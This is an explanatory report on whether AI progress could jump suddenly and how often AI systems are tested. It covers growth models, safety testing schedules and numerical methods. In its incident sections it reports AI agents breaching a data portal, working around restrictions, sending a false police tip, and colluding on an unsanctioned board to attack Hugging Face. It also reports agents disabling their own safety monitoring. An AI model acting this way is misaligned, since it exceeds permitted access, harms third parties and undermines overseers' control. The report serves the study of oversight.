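Even with h = 0.01, the computed value at t = 1 is only about 30. The program then continues past t = 1 without a warning, although the differential equation has no solution there. With h = 0.1, A passes a million at t = 1.6, and with h = 0.5 only at t = 3.5. A modeller who compares runs with different step sizes would notice the problem, because the result at t = 1 keeps growing as the step shrinks. The failure is more obvious with backward Euler, because with h = 0.5 its first step requires solving A = 1 + 0.5 · A², which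 has no real solution.

Few people who use such equations expect infinite capability. They take the date when the equation reaches infinity as a point by which it must have stopped being valid. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 von Foerster and two co-authors fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but that date has passed and the population is still finite.

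Recent models derive the exponent from the economics of research. Li and colleagues use a version in which the rate of improvement is proportional to E^λ · A^(1−β), where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much faster research goes with more labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others, which makes the exponent 1.39.

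That is above the threshold, but the exponent depends heavily on λ. Ord describes λ as at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same β, the exponent would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. An explosion requires the ratio λ/β to exceed 1, and one estimate that Li and colleagues cite gives a 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09 for that ratio.

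### Rounds that get shorter

Rounds of fixed length rule out an infinity, whatever the exponent. Ord then asks what happens when the rounds themselves get shorter. Let Aₙ be capability after n rounds and Tₙ the generation time of the nth round. He proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The gains in A add up without limit.

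If the times of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds take place before a fixed date and carry A past every level. This can happen even if the gains get smaller from round to round. If the sum of the times is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the sum of the gains is finite, A has a ceiling.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers and think twice as fast on each new generation. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If the generation times were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total would grow without limit. About 12,000 rounds would fit into ten years, and no finite period would contain infinitely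 many.

The theorem precisely separates singular processes from non-singular ones, but that distinction is not the one that matters most to someone planning for the next few years. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second is singular. But if both start from A = 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number after two years and a month, when the second is at about 3 and still needs about 98 years to become infinite.

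Most models omit growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. In a differential equation dA/dt = f(A), gaining a small amount dA takes a time dA/f(A). Growth is singular if the total time from A₀ to infinity is finite. For f(A) = A² and A₀ = 1, the total is 1. For f(A) = A · log A and A₀ = 10, the total is infinite, although growth is faster than any exponential. A would be about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

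Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. The usual power law cannot produce this kind of growth, because any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord finds that even among more general differential equations, only a narrow band produces it. But when improvement happens in rounds with a minimum length, accelerating growth normally takes this form.

A round in Ord's equation is a real length of time, such as the months it takes to design, train and deploy a successor, so a modeller can't choose to shorten it. It can be measured, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Each kind of improvement has its own generation time. Designing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, improving a model's training takes months, and rewriting the software that gives a model tools and instructions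 can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon unless the model itself also changes.

If generation times fall and then reach a floor, Ord expects growth to start at the exponential pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the generations, and settle into a faster exponential when they can't get any shorter. Capability later levels off as it nears some limit. Someone who fitted a curve to the second phase alone could easily make the mistake of predicting that capability would become infinite by some date. For example, growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third looks like the start of an explosion. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is about 1,300-fold after a year and finite at every date.

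### A fixed delay

Companies train several AI models at once and release updates between generations, so AI development does not advance in neat rounds. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for treating training as continuous in *GATE*, its model of AI and the economy. The model adds computing power to its largest training run at every step. Epoch AI also argues that the exact timing of runs matters little in the long term, because budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total.

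Overlapping rounds do make the curve smoother, but they do not remove the delay between discovering an improvement and using it. Li and colleagues show that the delay alone prevents an explosion. In their equation, the difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's software, while research labour depends on the software of D months ago. With B = A^β, it becomes

dB/dt = C · B(t − D)^(λ/β)

where C is a constant. During any stretch of D months, the right-hand side contains only values of B from before that stretch. Those are finite, so B is still finite at the end, and the same holds for the next stretch.

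The delay also slows growth early on. In Li and colleagues' example, growth starts at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months, but with a three-month delay it has grown only about tenfold by then. Growth with the delay still accelerates, and in the long run the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover a system that also has an instant feedback loop, such as AI improving its own working methods without waiting for deployment.

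### An explosion without a fixed date

A differential equation gives a single explosion date. Li and colleagues replace its smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability, A, by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as the system becomes more capable. This version can explode because there is no minimum wait.

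The result depends strongly on the size of the improvements. The table uses the exponent 1.39 and the same initial pace. Its last two columns refer to a test for acceleration.

| Gain from each improvement | Mean explosion date | 5 to 95 percent range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Mean time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 months |
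| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

When improvements are small and numerous, the random waits between them average out, and the model gives nearly the same date as the smooth equation. When improvements are large, the date depends on a few random waits, especially the first few, which are the longest on average. In the tenfold case, capability stays flat for an average of 15 months and then jumps. This model can therefore produce a sudden jump, but only because the modeller has chosen the size of the improvements, and Li and colleagues say that this size has no direct counterpart in data.

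The relative uncertainty in forecasts stays the same as the explosion approaches. At any moment in the doubling case, the mean time left is 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and the spread around that mean shrinks in proportion to it. A response that takes a year to prepare has to start while the expected wait is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. The initial expected wait is 4.5 months, so a response started then would have a lower chance than that.

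Not knowing the exponent makes the date much less certain. Li and colleagues vary λ/β over its 90 percent range in the smooth equation. They get an explosion in 74 percent of cases, with a median time of 17 months. In 15 percent of those cases it takes more than five years, because an exponent just above 1 makes an explosion certain but very slow to arrive.

The detection test asks whether improvements are arriving at a constant rate or a rising one. The observer knows the initial rate, sees every improvement and decides once. To keep both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss at 5 percent, the observer needs approximately

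n = (12 · z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where z is 1.645 and ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. For gains of 10 percent, ℓ is 0.39 · ln 1.1, or 0.037, and n is about 29. An exact calculation gives 30. They take 11.4 months on average, about two-thirds of the way to the explosion.

Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that someone who doesn't know the initial rate would need about 60 percent more improvements. Outsiders also see mainly released models, so many improvements reach them at once.

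### What the working models assume

The models researchers use for actual forecasts are larger and handle time in different ways. An early one, Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more computing power it would take to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's settings gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

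GATE adopted much of this approach. Its planner makes five independent choices for each of 160 years, so the program has to find 800 numbers. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to raise the planner's total welfare, using a method called gradient descent. Epoch AI reports that other time steps give similar results if they are short enough.

At its suggested settings, the formula for automation produces no jump in AI capability, whatever the time step. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10 percent until effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, reaches a threshold. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of that power until it reaches 100 percent. With the default settings, each tenfold increase above the threshold automates roughly another 15 percent of tasks. One setting controls how much of the distance to AGI this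 rise takes up, and its suggested range is 0.4 to 0.8. At zero, AI would automate nothing more until it could suddenly do everything. A user could also replace the formula with one that contains a jump, but the jump would then come from the user's assumption.

GATE's economy can still accelerate sharply near the end of automation, because tasks depend on one another. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks and the displaced workers don't move to the rest. With the default settings, the combined labour input is then only 2.9 times as large as before, because the other half of the tasks limits the total. At 90 percent of tasks it is 35 times as large, and at 99 percent about 1,200 times. A steady rise in what AI can do would therefore produce a late surge in output.

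An abrupt change in a run of GATE may be an error. Epoch AI warns that the model's search for the best plan can fail for some settings, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears. It describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own forecasts.

The third model advances by doublings. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI has taken over all AI research, with computing power held constant. Each pass through the program doubles the quality of the software, adds the time the doubling took, and calculates how long the next one will take:

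next doubling time = 2^(p · (1/R − 1)) · present doubling time

R measures the returns to research effort, and p measures how well researchers work in parallel. If R is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. R falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling, so the process always ends.

This works rather like adaptive step control. As progress speeds up, each pass covers less time, so the program can't step over the acceleration. But the program sets no minimum generation time. Software recently doubled about every three months, and Forethought's median estimate is that full automation would make this eight times faster, or one doubling every 11 days. Companies have usually needed much longer than that to train a large new model. Forethought therefore also tests a version in which part of the progress goes into making training faster, and finds that its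 broad conclusions hold.

Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress will. The scenario assumes that developers never pause to understand or check what they have built.

The AI Futures Model covers the path from today's systems to superintelligence. It estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding by extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI can complete. After that, progress depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, capability can double at ever shorter intervals without more computing power. The same formulas apply throughout, so reaching a milestone doesn't start a new process.

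With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, 26 percent of simulations go from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. His own estimate of the probability is higher, at 30 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

In these models, the choice of equations matters more than the length of the time step. The December 2025 version pushed back the expected date of fully automated coding by three to five years. AI Futures Project attributes that change mostly to a better model of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence about AI.

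### Is real progress smooth?

The best argument for smooth models is the record of scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a language model's performance from its computing power, size and amount of training data. GATE's developers rely on these laws to treat effective computing power as a summary of what AI can do. Researchers have also found many separate improvements to algorithms. If progress consists of many small gains, as in Li and colleagues' 1 percent case, a smooth curve is a good approximation.

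Scaling laws describe averages, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in what a system can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent in 90 percent. A system that almost always fails the task can therefore become one that usually completes it after a gain of less than five percentage points per step.

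Ord shows that the choice of scale can make measured capability infinite. If engineers measure capability as the average time between failures, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its reliability has only reached 100 percent. A jump in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a jump in overall ability.

Smooth models also assume that no single discovery changes the trend. Forethought says its model leaves out both a radically new kind of AI and an early end to progress, and expects it to underestimate the extremes in both directions. Epoch AI points out that an improvement to an algorithm may save little computing power in a small model and much more in a large one. Tests on small models could then miss most of the savings, which would not appear until a company used the improvement at full scale.

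Long gaps between releases can also produce jumps in capability. Forethought estimates that effective computing power for AI development has grown about tenfold a year. If a company trained one major model a year, its users would see one large step every year, even if the research behind it advanced a little every week. GATE treats training as continuous, which is reasonable for an economic forecast over decades, but a regulator can't use it to predict how much more capable next month's release will be.

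Smooth growth seems a good default assumption for yearly averages, but a poor one for particular abilities or for the months around a major release. The lack of a jump in GATE or Forethought's model is not evidence against a jump, because their equations rule jumps out.

### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would slow the feedback loop directly. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time, and any minimum above zero rules out singular growth.

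A wait between generations does not rule out very fast growth, and its length makes a large difference. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows about six. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability grows 16-fold in a year with the longer wait and 64-fold with the shorter one. If capability A starts at 1 and each generation adds A², it reaches 1,806 after a year with the longer wait and about 11 trillion with the shorter one.

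The wait might have no effect for a long time. In Solomonoff's example, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so a three-month minimum per doubling changes nothing for 45 months. The fifth doubling then takes three months instead of six weeks. By month 48, when the original process reaches infinity, the process with the minimum has completed only five doublings. If the wait were added to development time, it would matter sooner, because a nine-month generation would take a year.

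A rule like this also needs to define "much stronger". A company could release a series of slightly better models, each too small a step to trigger the wait, and use each to help build the next. AI that improves the software around an existing model could also avoid triggering the wait. Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. If they didn't, the rule wouldn't cover the shortest loop, and neither his theorem nor Li and colleagues' result about delays would apply.

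Slower growth gives people more time to study each generation, but it does not guarantee that they keep up. Li and colleagues describe a case in which capability grows only exponentially and almost all AI labour eventually goes into oversight, the work of monitoring and controlling AI. Oversight still falls further behind, because in this example the difficulty of improving oversight rises much faster than the difficulty of improving capability.

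## Are AI systems tested often enough to catch a jump as it happens?

AI systems are probably not tested often enough to catch a jump as it happens. An AI company can use a model internally before outsiders know what the model can do, and full reports on its risks come out a few times a year. Many tests also score success as all or nothing, which makes a jump hard to tell from a steady rise.

Model releases, test results and risk reports each show what AI systems can do at one moment. If an ability appears between two of them, the next one can show that the ability exists, but not whether it developed in a day or over several months.

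### How often the companies test

An evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets dates for reporting on such tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* mostly rely on events rather than fixed dates.

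| Company | What leads to a test or report | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular risk report | 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model | At release |
| Anthropic | An internal model with significantly greater risks of certain kinds | 30 days after the company determines this |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a risk threshold | No fixed interval |
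| Google DeepMind | Regular tests, and models that may be exceptionally more capable | No fixed interval |

Anthropic's regular report only has to be complete up to a coverage date, which may be 30 days before publication. An ability that appears the day after that date might not be fully reported for about seven months, because the current report comes out 30 days later and the next one six months after that. The rule for internal models can shorten this delay, but its 30-day period starts only once Anthropic has determined that a model is riskier, which requires testing the model first.

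In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training on an existing model. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, a sixfold rise takes about nine months. At a hundredfold a year, it takes less than five months. An interval based on computing power shrinks when progress speeds up, like the steps of an adaptive solver.

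But someone has to estimate this growth, and a surprising gain from a better algorithm is the hardest part to estimate. Anthropic once planned its tests around a sixfold safety margin. In a 2024 review, it admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

### From no successes to no failures

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated computer networks and tests whether AI models can break into them unaided. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest of these, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in.

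OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of a UK cybersecurity test, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

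Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. It also lists limits on this result: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The true change could be smaller than the leap from 0 to 100 percent that appears on a chart of success rates. A model that succeeds 22 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of failing 12 runs in a row, and one that succeeds 76 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. If a break-in takes 30 steps and any mistake ends it, raising the reliability of each step from about 95 to about 99 percent is enough to raise the overall success rate from 22 to 76 percent.

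So the results fit both a jump and a smooth rise measured at two points. The institute's blog post on the test also reports an earlier result, from April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a smaller, weakly defended network. That suggests fast progress over several months, but the two networks are too different to compare directly. Testing the versions between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and recording how far each got before it failed, would better distinguish a jump from a smooth rise than more pass-or-fail runs would.

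On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. The institute published its result nearly four months later.

For people who defend networks, the shape of the curve probably matters less than when attackers get such a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

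### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company crosses it when AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automated research is a plausible cause. The earlier pace is the fastest one sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. If effective computing power grew ninefold a year then, it would now have to grow 81-fold a year to cross the threshold.

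In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The next report came out on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR staff then examined internal data and interviewed employees until the end of October. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

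That figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement, which used an index combining many tests, was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

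Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could fit with a mere doubling of the pace of progress. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out faster, which brings her estimate to about ten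 times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The information in the August report was a month old when it came out, a lag that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found long at the current pace. But part of the problem already existed in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

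*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Publishing the estimate with its range would have fixed this problem, but reporting more often would not have.

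On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The acceleration also looks different in public releases alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had cautioned that Mythos was just one data point. When METR added unreleased models, dated by when most employees could use them, the faster pace looked sustained. But the record is still short. In Li and colleagues' example, an observer needs about 30 separate improvements of 10 percent each to detect acceleration reliably.

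### Scores and checkpoints

The way testers score a model can create a jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the apparent jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. Longer tests also showed that small models got a few sums exactly right, while short tests had recorded no correct answers.

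A jump can still be real even if partial-credit scoring smooths it out. A customer who needs a correct total can't use one with four digits right out of five, so an all-or-nothing score may be the better guide to when a model becomes useful or dangerous. A partial-credit score is better for predicting when that will happen.

Tests can also miss a real jump if it happens between measurements. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that language models abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. This happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) into training. If developers saved a checkpoint only every 10 billion tokens, the first one would already have the ability, and tests of the checkpoints would miss the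 change.

Frequent checkpoints may not be enough to catch a jump if the developer watches only the average. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, broke down a model's overall prediction error and found groups of examples on which the model improved suddenly while the total error fell smoothly. Averaging across examples hid these jumps, so measuring the total more often would not reveal them.

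Sudden changes can affect safety too. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on harmful material about a narrow topic, such as bad medical advice, and the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers followed the training closely and found an abrupt change inside the model that matched an abrupt change in its behaviour. Testing only the finished model would reveal the bad behaviour but not when it began.

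Scoring still affects the largest comparisons. In METR's analysis of Anthropic, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated, meaning that models already scored near the top. A saturated test cannot register a further jump, however often someone runs it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a METR study published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

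### Incidents that took months to surface

When an AI system does something harmful, someone has to notice and then tell the people affected. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. That three-month delay is about 400 times as long as the quickest successful run on the AI Security Institute's network.

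Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia. Filling in a web form takes minutes at most, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times reported that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

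In a larger incident in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside account came sooner, when METR published *Brief independent investigation* in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A monitor that checks each agent separately could miss such coordination even if it ran continuously.

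Safeguards can fail unnoticed for even longer. The August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. These delays come only from problems that someone eventually found, so the average delay for all incidents is probably longer.

### The cost of looking more often

Running an existing test can be cheap. The AI Security Institute reports a median cost of 168 dollars per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network, so 12 runs cost about 2,000 dollars. OpenAI has built automated evaluations for frequent use because its models now improve more often, sometimes without a major training run. It also still runs slower, expert-led studies.

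Careful assessments take much more work. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a working year for one person. Repeating it every quarter would take about two full-time people per company, plus the time of the employees they interview. Rushing can also make evaluations worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the extra days had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

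More frequent testing produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly signals danger 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a company that runs it four times a year has a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm that year. With weekly tests, the chance is 93 percent. A stricter criterion would reduce false alarms but could delay a real alarm.

Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. After discovering that its own models had taken unintended actions, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Testing capable agents more often therefore requires better isolation as well as more staff.

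Continuous monitoring could close some of the gaps between tests. Anthropic's policy sets a goal, called "eyes on everything", of logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Such logs could show within hours that an agent had left its permitted area, and would record when it happened. But they show only what a model has done, so they would not reveal that a model could break into a network if it had never tried. Monitoring therefore cannot replace evaluations.

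AI systems may also interfere with their own monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A monitoring system therefore needs a separate alarm that the agents cannot reach and that goes off when recording stops.

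## How can fast and slow processes be put in one model?

A modeller can remove the fast process, calculate it in shorter time steps than the rest of the model, sample it occasionally, or replace it with a random jump. Each method saves computing time by assuming something about the fast process, and can miss a sudden change when that assumption fails.

### Removing the fast variable

In the polluted lake, water and mud reach a balance within about a day, while the mud loses its chemical over about a decade. Someone interested only in the decade can leave the daily process out. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, writes such a system as

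ε · dx/dτ = f(x, y)

dy/dτ = g(x, y)

Here x is the fast variable, y is the slow one, and τ is time in units of the slow process. The small number ε is the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one, which is 1/3,650 for the lake. Setting ε to zero turns the fast equation into 0 = f(x, y). The modeller solves this for x and puts the result into the slow equation. For the lake, the solution is W = M, so the water always matches the mud. This leaves a single slow equation, which even an explicit method can solve in steps of a month. Two weeks after the spill, the true concentration in the water is within 0.03 percent of this answer.

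Biochemists use the same shortcut for enzymes. An enzyme binds a molecule, converts it and releases it. The amount of bound enzyme adjusts quickly, so biochemists set its rate of change to zero and get a formula for the speed of the reaction, V · S/(K + S). S is the amount of raw material, V is the top speed, and K is the value of S at which the reaction runs at half its top speed.

The shortcut works only if the fast variable returns to its equilibrium after a small push while the slow variable is held fixed. With one fast variable, this means ∂f/∂x, the rate at which f changes with x, must be negative. With several, small deviations grow or decay at rates set by numbers called eigenvalues. *Classical quasi-steady state reduction* (2016) includes among the conditions for Tikhonov's theorem that all nonzero eigenvalues have negative real parts. By Fenichel's theorem, the full system then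 has a slow path whose distance from the simplified one is at most proportional to ε. *Accuracy versus Predominance* (2025) calls this theory the rigorous foundation of the enzyme formula. But *Hunting ε*, a 2021 paper on enzyme kinetics, describes a reaction in which two sets of equilibria cross. Fenichel's theorem does not apply at the crossing, and it is unclear to what extent the simplified model holds nearby.

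### Where the equilibrium disappears

Kuehn's simplest example of a sudden transition is the fold:

ε · dx/dτ = −y − x²

dy/dτ = 1

Suppose x describes how clear a lake is, and y is the amount of fertiliser in it, measured relative to a critical level. Time is in years and ε is 0.01. While y is negative, the fast equation has two equilibria, x = √(−y) and x = −√(−y). Since ∂f/∂x is −2x, only the positive one is stable. As fertiliser builds up, the two equilibria move towards each other, meet at y = 0 and then vanish.

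The simplified model follows x = √(−y) towards zero, and its rate of change, −1/(2x), becomes infinite there. The full model behaves differently. A year before the critical level, a disturbance fades in about two days. Four days before it, when y is −0.01, fading takes 18 days, so the fast variable is no longer fast. When y reaches zero, x is still 0.16. It falls to zero 17 days later and to −1 after another 19 days, and within four more days it has dropped without limit. (A fuller model would have further terms that stop the fall in a new, murky state.)

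Past the fold, the equation 0 = −y − x² has no real solution, so the simplified program stops with an error, which at least serves as a warning. If the modeller has replaced the equation with a smooth curve fitted to past values of x and y, there is no error, because the curve continues past the fold.

An equilibrium can also lose its stability without disappearing. In a Hopf bifurcation, small oscillations around the equilibrium start to grow. Kuehn shows that in one version the oscillations stay small at first, while in the other the system jumps far away. The equation f = 0 still has a solution in both cases, so the simplified model follows the unstable equilibrium without any error message, much as backward Euler did with the power grid. The modeller can catch this by calculating the eigenvalues as the model runs and stopping when the real part of any of them approaches zero.

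### Averaging a fast cycle

Some fast variables never settle because they keep cycling. In that case, the modeller holds the slow variable fixed, follows the fast one through a full cycle, and averages its effect on the slow variable's rate of change. Many programs used by power engineers do something similar with alternating current, tracking the height and timing of the 50-hertz wave without simulating each oscillation.

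A model should average the effect of a fast process rather than the variable itself. A tidal current that runs in and out at up to 1 metre a second has an average velocity of zero, but if the wear on an undersea cable grows with the square of the speed, the average wear is half the wear at full speed.

Averaging over a fast cycle hides a transition that a single peak can set off. For example, suppose a sea wall stands 3 metres above the mean water level, tides reach 2 metres above and below that mean, and the sea rises 1 centimetre a year. In a model of the mean level, the water reaches the top of the wall after 300 years, but high tide gets there after 100. The average also becomes unreliable if the cycle changes shape or loses its stability, or if the slow variable changes noticeably within one cycle.

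### Separate steps for separate parts

If the fast process has to stay in the model, a multirate method can take one long step for the slow variables and many short ones for the fast variables. Suppose a model has 1,000 slow variables and ten fast ones. One-minute steps for all of them require 60,600 updates per simulated hour. If the slow variables take hourly steps instead, the total falls to 1,600.

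Many ocean models calculate surface waves in dozens of short time steps for each long step of the currents. They do this because surface waves cross the deep ocean at about 200 metres a second, while the waves between warm and cold layers travel at a few metres a second.

The fast part needs values of the slow variables between their updates, and usually gets them by interpolation. This hides a transition if the fast part changes sharply in the middle of a long step. If a pump fails ten minutes into a one-hour step, the slow part is calculated as though the pump were still running for the other 50 minutes. A well-designed program detects the large change, discards the long step and repeats it in shorter steps.

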